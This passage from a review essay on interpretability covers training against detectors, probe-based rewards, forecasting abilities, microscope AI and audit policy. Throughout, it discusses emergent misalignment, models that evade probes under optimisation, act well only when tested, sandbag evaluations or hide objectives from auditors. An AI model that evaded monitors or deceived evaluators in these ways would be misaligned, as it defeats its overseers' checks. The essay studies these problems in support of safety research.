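where z_k is the activity of feature k, z_k⁰ is its activity in a frozen copy of the original model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero unless training pushes a feature above its original level. (For features that misalignment had weakened, the sign is reversed.)

Language models judged the behaviour on prompts that had not been used to choose the features. When the training data was about financial advice, misaligned answers fell from 40% to 21% with a moderate penalty, and to 2.8% with a very strong one that also made 12% of answers incoherent. The same 20 features also worked when the training data was about other subjects. Across six domains, a penalty between those two in strength reduced emergent misalignment by 93%, while incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points and performance on the narrow task fell by about 4%.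 Penalising random features did not have this effect.

In their own comparison, this penalty gave a better trade-off than preventative steering, inoculation prompting and a penalty for drift. They did not compare it with selected data, which Kaczér and colleagues had found to work best. Both methods also require a misaligned model to start from. Researchers can easily create one with emergent misalignment, but nobody has a confirmed example of strategic deception.

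Enough optimization against a detector can make it unreliable. The results above all came from one pass through the training data. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for longer, misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties.

This somewhat supports Nanda's expectation, but the penalty did help for a while, as the modest version of the theory predicts. His team at Google DeepMind takes a similar middle position. It expects that enough pressure will break any such method, but is optimistic about steering a model towards one of two solutions, because eventually the other becomes easier to learn.

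### Probes as a reward

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire used probes to reward a model for correcting its own false claims. Checking a long answer normally requires a capable model with web search, which becomes expensive over thousands of training examples. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro check a sample of answers by Gemma 3 12B this way, then trained probes on Gemma's activations to predict Gemini's verdicts.

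One pair of probes located factual claims and flagged those that were probably false. Gemma then had to maintain, retract or correct each flagged claim, and another pair of probes scored the retraction or correction. Training rewarded high scores if the reply was also readable and on topic. The scoring probes used the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma, not those of the model in training.

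The finished system produced 58% fewer false claims, but the trained model by itself produced only 10% fewer. Inserting corrections into the answer as Gemma wrote it made the rest of the answer more accurate, which accounted for another 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for the remaining 13. Gemma without this training, but with the same monitor and inserted corrections, already produced roughly 31% fewer false claims.

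The smaller improvement in the model itself seems to be real. The trained model made as many factual claims as before, about 63 per answer, so it had not become vaguer. In a blind comparison of 1,000 pairs of answers, Gemini preferred the trained model's 50.9% of the time. The reward probes also selected good corrections from the trained model's activations as well as before, so training had not visibly degraded them. Prasad and colleagues conclude that in this case the behaviour was easier to learn than evading the probe, but caution that further optimisation might change this.

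The optimists of 2022 would have predicted this result, although a model has no incentive to hide a factual mistake such as a wrong date. The test was also only partly independent, because Gemini graded the final answers with much the same prompts and tools that had produced the probes' training labels. Any systematic error in its grading would affect both, but the researchers checked many of the labels by hand.

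The probes' clearest advantage was cost. Computing their rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search. The probes also outperformed a cheaper black-box method, in which Gemma rated its own corrections in words. When each method chose the best of 256 attempts by the untrained model, the probes' choices succeeded nearly 15 percentage points more often. A full comparison would require training a second model on the written ratings.

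### What human feedback teaches

Chatbot developers commonly train on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The two answers may differ in many ways, and the model can learn any of them. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to find such differences in Dolci, a widely used public dataset, and to predict before training how much each feature would change. Their predictions accounted for about 90% of the variation in these changes for features that mattered across the dataset, and 58% for features tied to particular kinds of prompt.

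The analysis revealed that some of the preferred answers complied with unsafe requests, and tests confirmed that models trained on Dolci refused fewer harmful requests afterwards. The researchers then tried several repairs. One was reward shaping, which subtracts the score s of an unwanted concept from the reward r:

r′ = r − λs

With a negative λ, the same formula strengthens a concept instead. In models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, reward shaping was the only method that fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without increasing unnecessary refusals. Filtering the data could only keep a model from learning something bad. Steering worked less well, and inoculation prompting worked so inconsistently that the researchers left it out of this comparison.

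Other behaviours barely changed. Bhalla and colleagues tried to stop a model from flattering users who propose theories in physics, writing questionable fan fiction, recognising which benchmark a question came from, and inventing links to sensitive resources. Even the best method produced a statistically reliable reduction only in the invented links. The researchers suspect that the other behaviours are linked to broader ones that the model also learns from the data.

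This work gives the team that chooses the training data and reward something to act on. To find out whether the autoencoder is necessary, the team could have a language model read the same pairs of answers and list what distinguishes the preferred ones, then compare how well this list and the autoencoder's list predict the trained model's behaviour.

Nanda's theory of *improving human feedback* is about the trained model's reasons for acting, so a better reward is not enough. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model that computes its score from labelled features, which lets a developer see why an answer scored well. But a model trained on that reward could learn to produce answers with all the right features for a bad reason, and the developer would not be able to tell from the reward.

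### Stopping a run

A developer can also use an interpretability tool to flag bad training runs, without including its output in the loss. The developer could then stop those runs early and use the saved compute to try several training schemes or starting points.

The benefit of restarting training when a check flags a model depends on how much the runs differ. Suppose that 20% of runs produce a flawed model, and that the check catches 80% of these and never flags a good one. Of 100 runs, 80 good models and 4 flawed ones pass, so the share of flawed models falls from 20% to about 5%. But if the training method always produces the flaw, every model that passes is flawed, however often the developer restarts. When the check flags a model, the developer should therefore look for the cause before restarting.

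The black-box alternative is to read what the model writes during training. Google DeepMind ran language-model graders over transcripts from Gemini 3 Pro's reinforcement learning and found evaluation awareness and unusual displays of emotion, among other things. Behaviour that training reinforces will usually appear in some transcripts, so to add anything, a white-box method has to detect problems earlier or catch ones that the transcripts don't reveal. To test whether it does, researchers could save copies of a model throughout a training run that produces a known flaw, and record when each method first raises an alarm and how often it raises one in harmless runs.

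### Recursive training and short explanations

Informed oversight applies such checks to schemes in which each model helps to train a more capable successor. A flaw that escapes one check can pass to every later model. If each round had an independent 5% chance of letting a flaw through, the chance that none got through in ten rounds would be about 60%. Each experiment above involves a single round. A direct test would be to plant a flaw in an early model and see whether the checks detect it before its successors inherit it.

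A model trained to give answers that people rate as correct may learn to predict what people will believe instead of reporting what it knows. If someone has tampered with a security camera, for example, such a model would say the building is empty because the picture shows an empty building. Nanda credits Tao Lin with the idea of addressing this by penalising models whose behaviour needs a long explanation. The idea assumes that simulating a human observer takes more explaining than reporting the facts.

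That assumption may be false, since human beliefs are sometimes simpler than the facts. The method also requires a reliable way to find and measure the shortest explanation, but Gao reports that existing explanations score zero on the strictest tests. Researchers could start with small models that they can explain well. The task should be one where the researchers know the truth but simulated observers are sometimes fooled. They would train models with and without the penalty, then compare the models' answers when the observers are wrong.

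### Use in production

*Conditional misalignment* says that preventative steering is not commonly used to train production models. It cites a 2025 study that found inoculation prompting reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% and recommended it for production training. Developers can easily adopt a new prompt, but methods that use activations require substantial changes to the training software. Google DeepMind therefore expects that such methods would need significant success before anyone used them in production.

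The team thinks these tools are most likely to succeed where better data is hard to make, for example in stopping a model from behaving well in training but not in real use. Emergent misalignment is a poor proxy for that problem, since a small amount of well-chosen data prevents most of it. A better proxy would be a model that misbehaves only when it believes nobody is testing it. Its developers could train one copy with a white-box tool and another with the most realistic data they can produce, then compare the copies in situations that neither recognises as a test.

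A developer that adopts such a tool should keep some of its detectors out of training. Prasad and colleagues partly did this by never rewarding or penalising the model for what the probes that flag false claims detected. A developer that trains against every detector it has will have none left to give independent evidence in the audit before release.

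## Predicting future systems and extracting knowledge from models

Developers also make decisions about models that do not exist yet, such as whether to train a larger one and which precautions to prepare. *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* includes two theories about such models: better prediction of future systems, and forecasting sudden jumps in capability or alignment. Under a third theory, microscope AI, people would learn from a model's internals instead of deploying it.

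Microscope AI is therefore tied to a clear decision, but the list includes no use for a forecast. A developer who expected a dangerous ability could test for it more often, improve security before training starts, or cancel the run. Improving security in time or cancelling the run requires a forecast before training, but testing more often requires only a rough idea of when to test.

A forecast can also make a developer less cautious. Discussing scaling laws, which predict a model's average loss from its size and training data, Nanda said in a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP that forecasting matters more than understanding for changing what AI developers do, but less for judging a particular model. He thought the most important effect of scaling laws was to convince companies that larger models would keep improving, and he found it plausible that the work had done more harm than good.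 A theory of impact for forecasting therefore has to explain why a developer would respond to a forecast with caution.

### Induction heads

Nanda's list gives induction heads as its example of better prediction. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied these attention heads in 34 language models over the course of training. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", an induction head makes "sat" more likely as the next word. This takes two heads in different layers:

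1. A head in an earlier layer copies information about each token into the token after it, so the activations at "sat" record that "cat" came before.
2. At the second "cat", the induction head looks for a token that came after "cat", finds "sat", and raises its probability.

The researchers measured how much a model benefits from earlier text by comparing its loss at the 500th token with its loss at the 50th. The difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of information) between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, perhaps 1 to 2% of the way through for a large model. Induction heads formed in the same period. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing the name "Dursleys" when it was repeated, but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Mrs" had previously come before "Dursley".

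Segerie objects that interpretability did not find this jump. Researchers were already measuring the loss during training, and they could see the new ability by asking a model to copy a random sequence. Interpretability only showed that induction heads appeared at the same time. He also points out that the image generator DALL-E 2 could not spell words, but its competitor Imagen could two months later, and nobody used interpretability to learn this. He would read new machine learning papers to see what future systems will look like. Ngo replies that nobody can foresee the uses of basic understanding. This is a reason to do the research, but it is not evidence that interpretability can forecast anything.

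Segerie is right about how researchers found the jump, but Olsson and colleagues also used the mechanism to make a prediction. One-layer models never form induction heads, because a single layer cannot combine two heads in sequence. If that is why these models never make the jump, they should make it once the architecture does the first head's work for them. The researchers therefore changed each head's "keys", the vectors that determine which tokens the head attends to:

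k′ⱼ = σkⱼ + (1 − σ)kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the key for token j, and σ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. The new key contains information about both the previous token and the current one. One-layer models with this change did show the jump, and deeper models showed it earlier than they had without the change. However, the jump was already well known when the prediction was made, and Olsson and colleagues caution that other mechanisms may contribute in large models.

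Predicting when a jump will happen is harder. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified transformer trained on a minimal task, the time until an induction head appears grows with the square of the input length. Doubling a long input would therefore roughly quadruple that time. If a rule like this also held for real language models, a developer could use it to decide when to test a model.

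### Grokking

Segerie's other example of explanation after the fact is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to handle new ones. He asked whether there were any counterexamples to this pattern of late explanation. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) had already come close to one in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where they found internal measures that changed before the network's accuracy on new examples did.

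Researchers trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so that 100 + 20 = 7. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right, but did badly on the other pairs until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

The finished network turned the numbers a and b into angles and added the angles. It scored each possible answer c with a sum of cosines of the form

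cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/113

Each cosine is largest when c is the correct answer. The network used five values of k, which the researchers call its key frequencies. The five cosines reinforce one another only at the correct answer.

The researchers used this explanation to define two new measures. Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output contains only the key frequencies, so it falls as the network learns to add angles. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples after the key frequencies are removed, so it rises as the network relies less on memory.

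| Epochs | Loss on new pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| 1,400–9,400 | Stays high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The internal measures therefore started to change about 8,000 epochs before the sudden drop. But the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network, so nobody could have calculated these measures during a first training run. Nanda and colleagues say they could not predict when the drop would happen. The sum of the squared weights also fell during the middle period, and anyone can calculate that without knowing how the network adds. But without the explanation, nobody would have had much reason to read this decrease as a sign of the coming drop.

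A month after Segerie's post, Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) gave a better answer to it in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*. They proposed that a memorising circuit and a generalising circuit compete inside the network. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours whichever circuit needs smaller weights to produce equally confident answers. The memorising circuit has to store every new training example, so it needs larger weights as the dataset grows, but the generalising circuit does not. At some critical dataset size, the two should be equally efficient.

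The theory implied two behaviours that, as far as Varma and colleagues knew, nobody had reported. A network that has grokked should lose its ability to generalise if training continues on a dataset well below the critical size. Near the critical size, a network should generalise late and only partly. The researchers observed both behaviours in one-layer transformers, and in one case of partial generalisation, accuracy on new examples levelled off at 83%.

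These predictions are a counterexample to the claim that interpretability only explains behaviour afterwards, if a theory about circuits counts as interpretability. The theory assumes that there are two kinds of circuit with different efficiencies, but it doesn't require a detailed explanation of either. The predictions concerned small networks like those that inspired the theory, so they are weak evidence that researchers could forecast a dangerous ability in a much larger language model.

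### Forecasting from behaviour

Any forecast from a model's internals has to compete with forecasts from its behaviour, which can be quite good. Some sudden jumps in performance disappear when researchers use a finer measure. Suppose a model has to write a ten-digit answer and gets each digit right independently with probability p. The chance that the whole answer is right is p¹⁰, which rises from about 11% to 60% as p rises from 0.8 to 0.95. Scoring only complete answers would therefore show a jump even if accuracy on each digit improved steadily. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps but not all of them, since others also appear in continuous measures.

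Snell and colleagues developed a method for forecasting abilities that small models do not yet show. Fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale than it otherwise would. They measured how this shift depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and could then predict whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. Another method uses the most harmful responses in a small sample of queries to estimate the risk across up to a thousand times as many queries. Neither method requires an explanation of the model's internals.

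Another way to find general principles is to develop a mathematical theory of deep learning. One reader of Segerie's post argued that this was more direct, and that interpretability should mainly show where such theories fail. Another reader gave the example of the model trained on Othello moves, which had learnt to represent the board, a surprising result under several leading theories. Interpretability could therefore improve forecasts indirectly, by helping researchers reject a bad theory before they extrapolate from it.

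### A prediction registered before training

To test the two forecasting theories, researchers should publish predictions about a larger model before its training starts. The predictions would cover abilities and traits that matter to the developer, such as finding security flaws or deceiving users. Two teams would study the behaviour of the same smaller models throughout training, but only one could examine the models' internals. That team would also have to state the mechanism behind each of its predictions.

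Each team would give the probability pᵢ that trait i will appear by a certain point in training. Afterwards, the researchers could compare the teams by their Brier scores:

B = (1/n) Σ(pᵢ − oᵢ)²

where oᵢ is 1 if the trait appeared and 0 if it did not, and lower scores are better. Suppose that 5 of 20 traits appear. A team that gave every trait a 25% chance would score 0.19. A team that gave 60% to the five that appear and 15% to the others would score 0.06. The researchers should ideally train the larger model several times from different random starting weights, because some runs develop quite differently from the rest. The developer should also say in advance which probabilities would make it add a precaution or cancel the run.

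A developer can notice a jump in a model's abilities during training by testing every saved copy. An internal signal therefore helps only if it comes early enough to allow a response that would no longer be possible after the next test. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that internal changes can come before better performance in language models. In one study, circuits for recalling facts formed while the model's factual knowledge was barely improving, and before that knowledge began to improve quickly. In another, attention heads that track grammar appeared before the model did better on a grammar test.

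In both cases, researchers found the early sign by looking back through saved copies. Barez and colleagues say that nearly all the evidence that internals can give early warning is retrospective, and that forecasting of broader capability jumps relevant to safety remains underdeveloped. The local learning coefficient, which measures how many different settings of the weights give nearly the same loss, changes at known stages of training, but nobody has yet shown that it can predict a stage before it happens.

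### Predicting the effects of fine-tuning

Researchers have come closest to real forecasts in work on fine-tuning, including emergent misalignment. Barez and colleagues report that activation features associated with personas can predict whether a fine-tuned model will become broadly misaligned. They also cite work that used signals available before fine-tuning to predict how aligned the resulting model would be. With the persona vectors used in preventative steering, researchers can project training data onto the vector for a trait, such as flattery, and flag datasets or individual examples likely to strengthen that trait. Bhalla and colleagues predicted how training on the Dolci dataset would change a model's features.

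These predictions can help the team that chooses the training data decide which examples to remove before training. They are also easier to make than forecasts of a larger model's abilities, because researchers can already examine the model they are about to fine-tune.

The obvious baseline is again a language model that reads the training data. Subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's hidden bias from seemingly unrelated data such as number sequences, would be a hard test for it. A preregistered comparison could include such datasets along with ordinary ones and use both methods to predict which traits the fine-tuned model will acquire. If only the white-box method flagged the number sequences, and it didn't also flag many harmless datasets, that would show a clear advantage.

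### Microscope AI and the AlphaZero studies

The grokking study is also a small example of microscope AI. Nanda and colleagues worked out the network's method of addition from its weights, and a person could use that method without running the network. But the method relies on textbook trigonometry, and nobody needs it to add. For microscope AI to replace deployment, people would have to learn something new from a model and then use that knowledge to do valuable work.

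Segerie doubts that researchers can extract new knowledge from a model by reverse engineering it. He thinks nobody would learn category theory by reverse engineering the brain of the mathematician Terence Tao, and observes that Go players learn from the moves of Go programs, not from their weights. He also argues that discovering new facts usually requires experiments, so a system capable of it would have to act in the world, which microscope AI is supposed to avoid. DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero is a partial exception because it could do all its experiments inside a game, by playing against itself. Many tasks that people want AI to do have no simulator that good.

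Segerie cites *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) as evidence that studying AlphaZero yielded no new chess knowledge. The paper is poor evidence for that claim because the researchers trained their probes to find concepts that chess players already knew. They found many of these concepts, even though AlphaZero had never seen a human game. The paper ends with the question of whether people could also learn something new from AlphaZero.

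Two months after Segerie's post, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to do this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023). They used both AlphaZero's network and its search through possible moves to look for directions in its activations that accounted for its plans. They kept directions that contained information present in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and that helped another AI system choose AlphaZero's moves. They then selected chess positions that illustrated the concept each direction represented.

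Four grandmasters each studied three or four concepts. They first tried to find the best move in a set of positions. Then they saw the same positions with the moves AlphaZero chose and the lines of play it had calculated. Finally, they tried new positions that illustrated the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Positions shown over the three phases |
|---|---|---|---|
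| 1 | 0% | 42% | 36 |
| 2 | 33% | 58% | 36 |
| 3 | 25% | 42% | 36 |
| 4 | 38% | 44% | 48 |

In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, then retreated to the same square. The grandmaster called this clever. He or she found AlphaZero's move in none of the first four positions for that concept, and then in two of four new ones.

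All four players improved, but each test contained only 12 or 16 positions, and the fourth player's gain was one extra correct answer. The players solved different positions before and after the lesson, and the second set may have been easier. No control group practised without seeing AlphaZero's moves. But players sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another, so the scores may understate what they had learnt.

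The study weakens Segerie's claim that people cannot learn anything new this way, but it partly supports his point about Go players. The researchers used interpretability to select the positions, but the grandmasters learnt from AlphaZero's moves and calculations. To measure what the selection added, researchers could teach a second group with positions chosen by a simpler rule, such as picking those where AlphaZero's move differs most from strong players' choices. If both groups improved equally, examining the activations would not have made the teaching more effective.

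Even a large gain would not show that microscope AI reduces risk. A reader of Nanda's list suggested that extracting knowledge from models could speed up all the sciences, which Nanda counted as microscope AI. The reader admitted that this would not clearly make AI less likely to kill people, though it might leave humanity wiser and on a more equal footing with AI systems. The risk falls only if someone decides not to deploy a dangerous model as a result. Segerie thinks that decision is unlikely because it goes against almost every economic incentive.

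An experiment on that decision would have to measure how much people lose by not using the model. One group of experts would study what researchers had extracted from the model's internals and then work without it. A second group would learn from a fixed collection of its answers and explanations, and a third would use the model freely. If the first group did nearly as well as the third, a developer could keep the model undeployed and lose little. Comparing the first two groups would show whether looking inside the model was necessary. The second group would be a stronger baseline for a language model than for AlphaZero, which could not explain its moves in words.

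## Informing policy, industry norms and cooperation between developers

Several theories on Nanda's list depend on people outside the company that trained the model. A regulator, rival developer or skeptical researcher has to believe a result about a model whose weights they may never see, and act differently because of it.

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* says little about who would act under each theory, so the table suggests who they might be and what evidence they would need. The last column gives the shorter routes that Segerie proposes in the appendix to *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*.

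| Theory | Who would act | Evidence they would need | Segerie's shorter route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation | Legislators and regulators, who can demand a test or block a release | A test that different auditors can repeat with the same result | Tests of behaviour |
| Norms of due diligence | Executives and boards of AI companies | A method that competitors also accept as part of a proper check | Tests of behaviour |
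| Trust between developers | A rival deciding how fast to move | Proof that the other developer inspects its models and heeds the results | Governance work and outreach to experts |
| Persuading sceptics | Researchers and officials who doubt the danger | A real model with a bad aim that they can see inside it | Game-playing models that already bluff |
| Coordinating a slowdown | Governments and leading developers together | Models that seem aligned but are deceptive | Other ways of showing that a model is deceptive |
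| Change of culture | Nobody in particular | Explanations good enough to make their absence noticeable | Outreach, interviews, standards and benchmarks |

### Amodei's race against time

The best-known case for several of these theories is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He argues that people disagree about AI risk partly because nobody can catch a model in the middle of a power-seeking thought, which leaves only theoretical arguments that convince some people completely and others not at all. He hopes for a "brain scan" that would find most kinds of flaw in a model, and says Anthropic's goal is interpretability that "can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

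He does not want governments to mandate such scans yet, because it isn't clear what a law should require. Instead, he proposes requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. Companies could then learn from one another, and outsiders could see which ones behave more responsibly. He also wants controls on chip exports to China, which he thinks could give democracies a lead of one or two years. They could use some of that time to work on interpretability before building the most powerful systems.

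Amodei would bet strongly on a reliable scan within five to ten years, between 2030 and 2035, but he thought that AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. A two-year delay from then would end by 2029. The lead is therefore long enough only if the scan arrives earlier than he forecast or powerful AI arrives later than he feared. The audits of planted flaws do not suggest that the 2027 goal is close, since agents without the training data usually missed a planted objective even with Anthropic's newest tool.

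Nanda lists interpretability as a source of the evidence that persuades people to slow down. Amodei instead wants the slowdown to come first, to give interpretability time to mature, so something else has to persuade governments to accept the slowdown.

The disclosure proposal is more modest and does not need a finished scan. But a company can look responsible by describing impressive tools that changed none of its decisions. A more useful disclosure would include the auditors' conclusions before and after they used the tools, and the flaws the tools missed.

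### Segerie's alternatives

Segerie thinks that a public statement on AI risk, which many experts signed in 2023, did more for coordination than interpretability probably ever will. He accepts that evidence of a deceptive model could help bring about a slowdown. But if DeepMind announced that it had found deception in a language model, he would expect the researchers to have found it by ordinary prompting. He also doubts that a technical demonstration of a hidden goal would mean much to people without technical training, and fears that by the time such an example exists, it will be too late.

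One recent policy decision fits his view. In June 2026 the US president ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to scrutinise frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as seemingly a reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks. If so, evidence of what models could do was enough to prompt the order, without an explanation of how they did it. Behavioural evidence is less likely to suffice for the case on Nanda's list in which a deceptive model behaves well in every test.

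Segerie gives less support for the alternatives than for his case against interpretability. He writes that two makers of educational videos have plausibly reduced risk more than all interpretability research combined. A commenter on *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* replied that Segerie mostly asserts the value of such work, so readers who disagree have no argument to assess. To compare advocacy with interpretability, somebody would have to measure its effects as strictly as Segerie wants to measure those of interpretability.

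Segerie sees some value in interpretability as outreach, although the heading of his section on it ends in a question mark. An odd token that makes a model behave strangely can show people that these systems fail in unexpected ways. The model trained on Othello moves can show sceptics that a network has learnt something about the world, though Segerie wonders whether its skill at the game should have been enough to convince them. The message he likes best is that people have basically no idea how the models work.

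That message doesn't require any progress in interpretability, and it would become less true if the field succeeded. Outreach therefore justifies a few memorable demonstrations rather than a large research programme. It could also have the opposite effect, because an audience that hears about brain scans for AI may conclude that experts have the problem under control. Segerie's main complaint is that interpretability reinforces the idea that people must build dangerous systems and then align them. Amodei more or less accepts that idea, since he thinks people can steer AI progress but can't stop it. Segerie would rather slow it down for decades, so the two would disagree about strategy even if they agreed on how well the tools work.

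The theories about culture are the least specific about which decision interpretability would change. Wiblin describes the field's growth from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years. Nanda hoped that better understanding would make its absence elsewhere more obvious. Segerie suspects the reverse has happened, because beautiful results draw people into machine learning who then improve capabilities. A better measure than the number of researchers would be whether teams with interpretability training delay or change releases more often than similar teams without it.

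### Trust between rivals

In 2023, Shah argued that rivals have less reason to race against a developer known for deep audits, which is the most concrete version of the cooperation theory. He had no strong opinion on how large such effects would be.

An audit gives a rival less reason to hurry only if the rival knows about it, believes that it can find a serious flaw, and believes that the developer would hold back a model that failed. The rival must also care more about the danger than about losing customers. A developer with a good audit might move faster because it feels safer, which would give its rivals more reason to hurry. An audit of a finished model also gives little evidence of what the developer will do with the next one.

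Rival developers are also unlikely to share their weights with one another, since anyone with the weights can copy the model. An outside auditor would have to inspect the weights and report the result, and rivals would have to trust that the auditor had enough access and competence.

Researchers could begin to test the theory with a game in which pairs of teams choose between a fast release and a delayed one. Some teams would learn nothing about the other team's safety checks, some would learn that it runs behavioural tests, and some would learn that it also lets an outsider examine its model's internals (white-box access). If the last two groups chose the fast release equally often, white-box access would not have increased trust. Experienced executives would be more informative participants than students. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

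### What the rules ask for

European rules come closest to calling for evidence from a model's internals. Developers can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, but they may also show it in other ways, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The overview gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement. From then on, the Commission could demand information, seek access to models or have them recalled.

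The code's safety chapter covers the most capable models, those whose effects could spread across the EU market. Developers who sign it promise to give their evaluation teams adequate access. "As appropriate", this includes access to activations, raw output scores and gradients (which show how a small internal change would affect the output). Outside evaluators get access on the same terms, subject to security precautions. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. A developer does not need outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already judged safe, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified.

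The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, so an evaluator who wants activations may have to show that black-box access is not enough. The experiments on auditing give mixed support for that claim. The code's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, adversarial testing and model organisms, but not interpretability, though it lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk.

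However, the code requires evaluations that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risk of a model deceiving its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly. If researchers showed that suppressing evaluation awareness gave more accurate results than using realistic scenarios, developers might have to adopt suppression even if the code's text stayed the same. A clear improvement in evaluation methods can even require a developer to revise an existing report, if it gives reason to think the old assessment was wrong. The code therefore favours interpretability once it outperforms the alternatives, which is roughly the standard that Segerie and the DeepMind team apply.

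Illinois has gone furthest in the United States on audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to developers of frontier models and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), neither California nor New York requires this.

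According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has met its obligations under the Act and whether its internal controls ensure that it does. The auditor gets access to all necessary materials but must follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules (DLA Piper, 2026). Nothing in this task clearly requires access to the model's weights, though an auditor could argue that some part of it does. The auditor could confirm that the developer ran every promised test without giving an opinion on whether the model has a hidden goal. If the developer had promised a white-box test, the auditor could presumably check that too.

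DLA Piper also describes a draft federal bill that would have the government license and oversee the organisations that audit large developers. The licensing agency would be an obvious audience for research on auditing methods, because it could decide what skills and access a licensed auditor needs.

In September 2026, the president and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements. The companies promise internal controls, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee that receives the reports. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes a promise to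 monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models during training and deployment. A developer could use probes for this monitoring, or only read transcripts.

The companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, though Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not set a common testing method. Those meetings are the clearest current opportunity to set norms in the way Nanda's theory describes. The six companies could agree, for example, to let outside evaluators run their own probes on every new flagship model.

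Developers' own safety frameworks could go further than any of these rules. Under the EU code, a framework must usually define risk tiers by models' capabilities, and may add tendencies such as deceptiveness. Behavioural tests can measure capabilities, so a tier based only on capabilities gives a developer no reason to look for a hidden goal. Amodei expected in 2025 that scans of a model's internals would be a key part of testing for the more dangerous models in Anthropic's framework, but this did not commit the company to a particular test. Anthropic has since published evidence from internals for several models, but neither the Illinois law nor the accord requires developers to produce such evidence, and the EU code requires it only where appropriate.

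### Would two teams reach the same finding?

A regulator cannot fairly block a release because of a flaw that one auditor finds and the next does not. If each team independently finds a real flaw with probability p, then

chance that both find it = p²

chance that only one finds it = 2p(1 − p)

Anthropic's pooled agents found the planted objective in 42% of attempts. At that rate, two independent audits would both find it about 18% of the time and disagree about 49% of the time. A regulator who acted when either audit reported a flaw would catch it 66% of the time, but would also wrongly flag more models without the flaw. If each audit wrongly flagged 10% of those models, the pair would wrongly flag 19%. Requiring both audits to agree would reduce false positives to 1%, but would also reduce detection to 18%.

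There appears to be no published test in which separate organisations examine the same weights with equal access and report their findings to a regulator. The human auditing game is the closest experiment with separate teams, but the teams had unequal access, so it cannot show how often equally equipped teams agree. AuditBench's repeated runs all used the same agent, so they measure consistency within one method.

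Such a test should include models without a planted flaw, because teams that always find nothing agree perfectly. The organisations should also choose their own tools, because two teams using the same sparse autoencoder could make the same mistake, and their agreement would look more convincing than it should.

### Showing an auditor only the good evidence

Developers know far more about their models than auditors do, and can choose what auditors see. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being flawed, and an audit detects an existing flaw 42% of the time and never flags a sound model. If an independent auditor runs the audit once and finds nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 13%. If the developer runs it five times and shows only a clean result, the chance stays at almost 20%, because a flawed model has a 99% chance of passing at least once.

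The developer could mislead an auditor without lying. It could choose a layer where a probe finds nothing, or show that removing one circuit stops a behaviour on the prompts it selected. An auditor who could not choose other layers or prompts would have no way to discover a second circuit that produces the same behaviour.

The EU code has a partial safeguard for behavioural tests. It requires developers to give the Commission's AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the office asks. The code has no matching rule for activations, but a regulator could adapt the idea by choosing the prompts and layers at random after the developer has committed to a particular set of weights.

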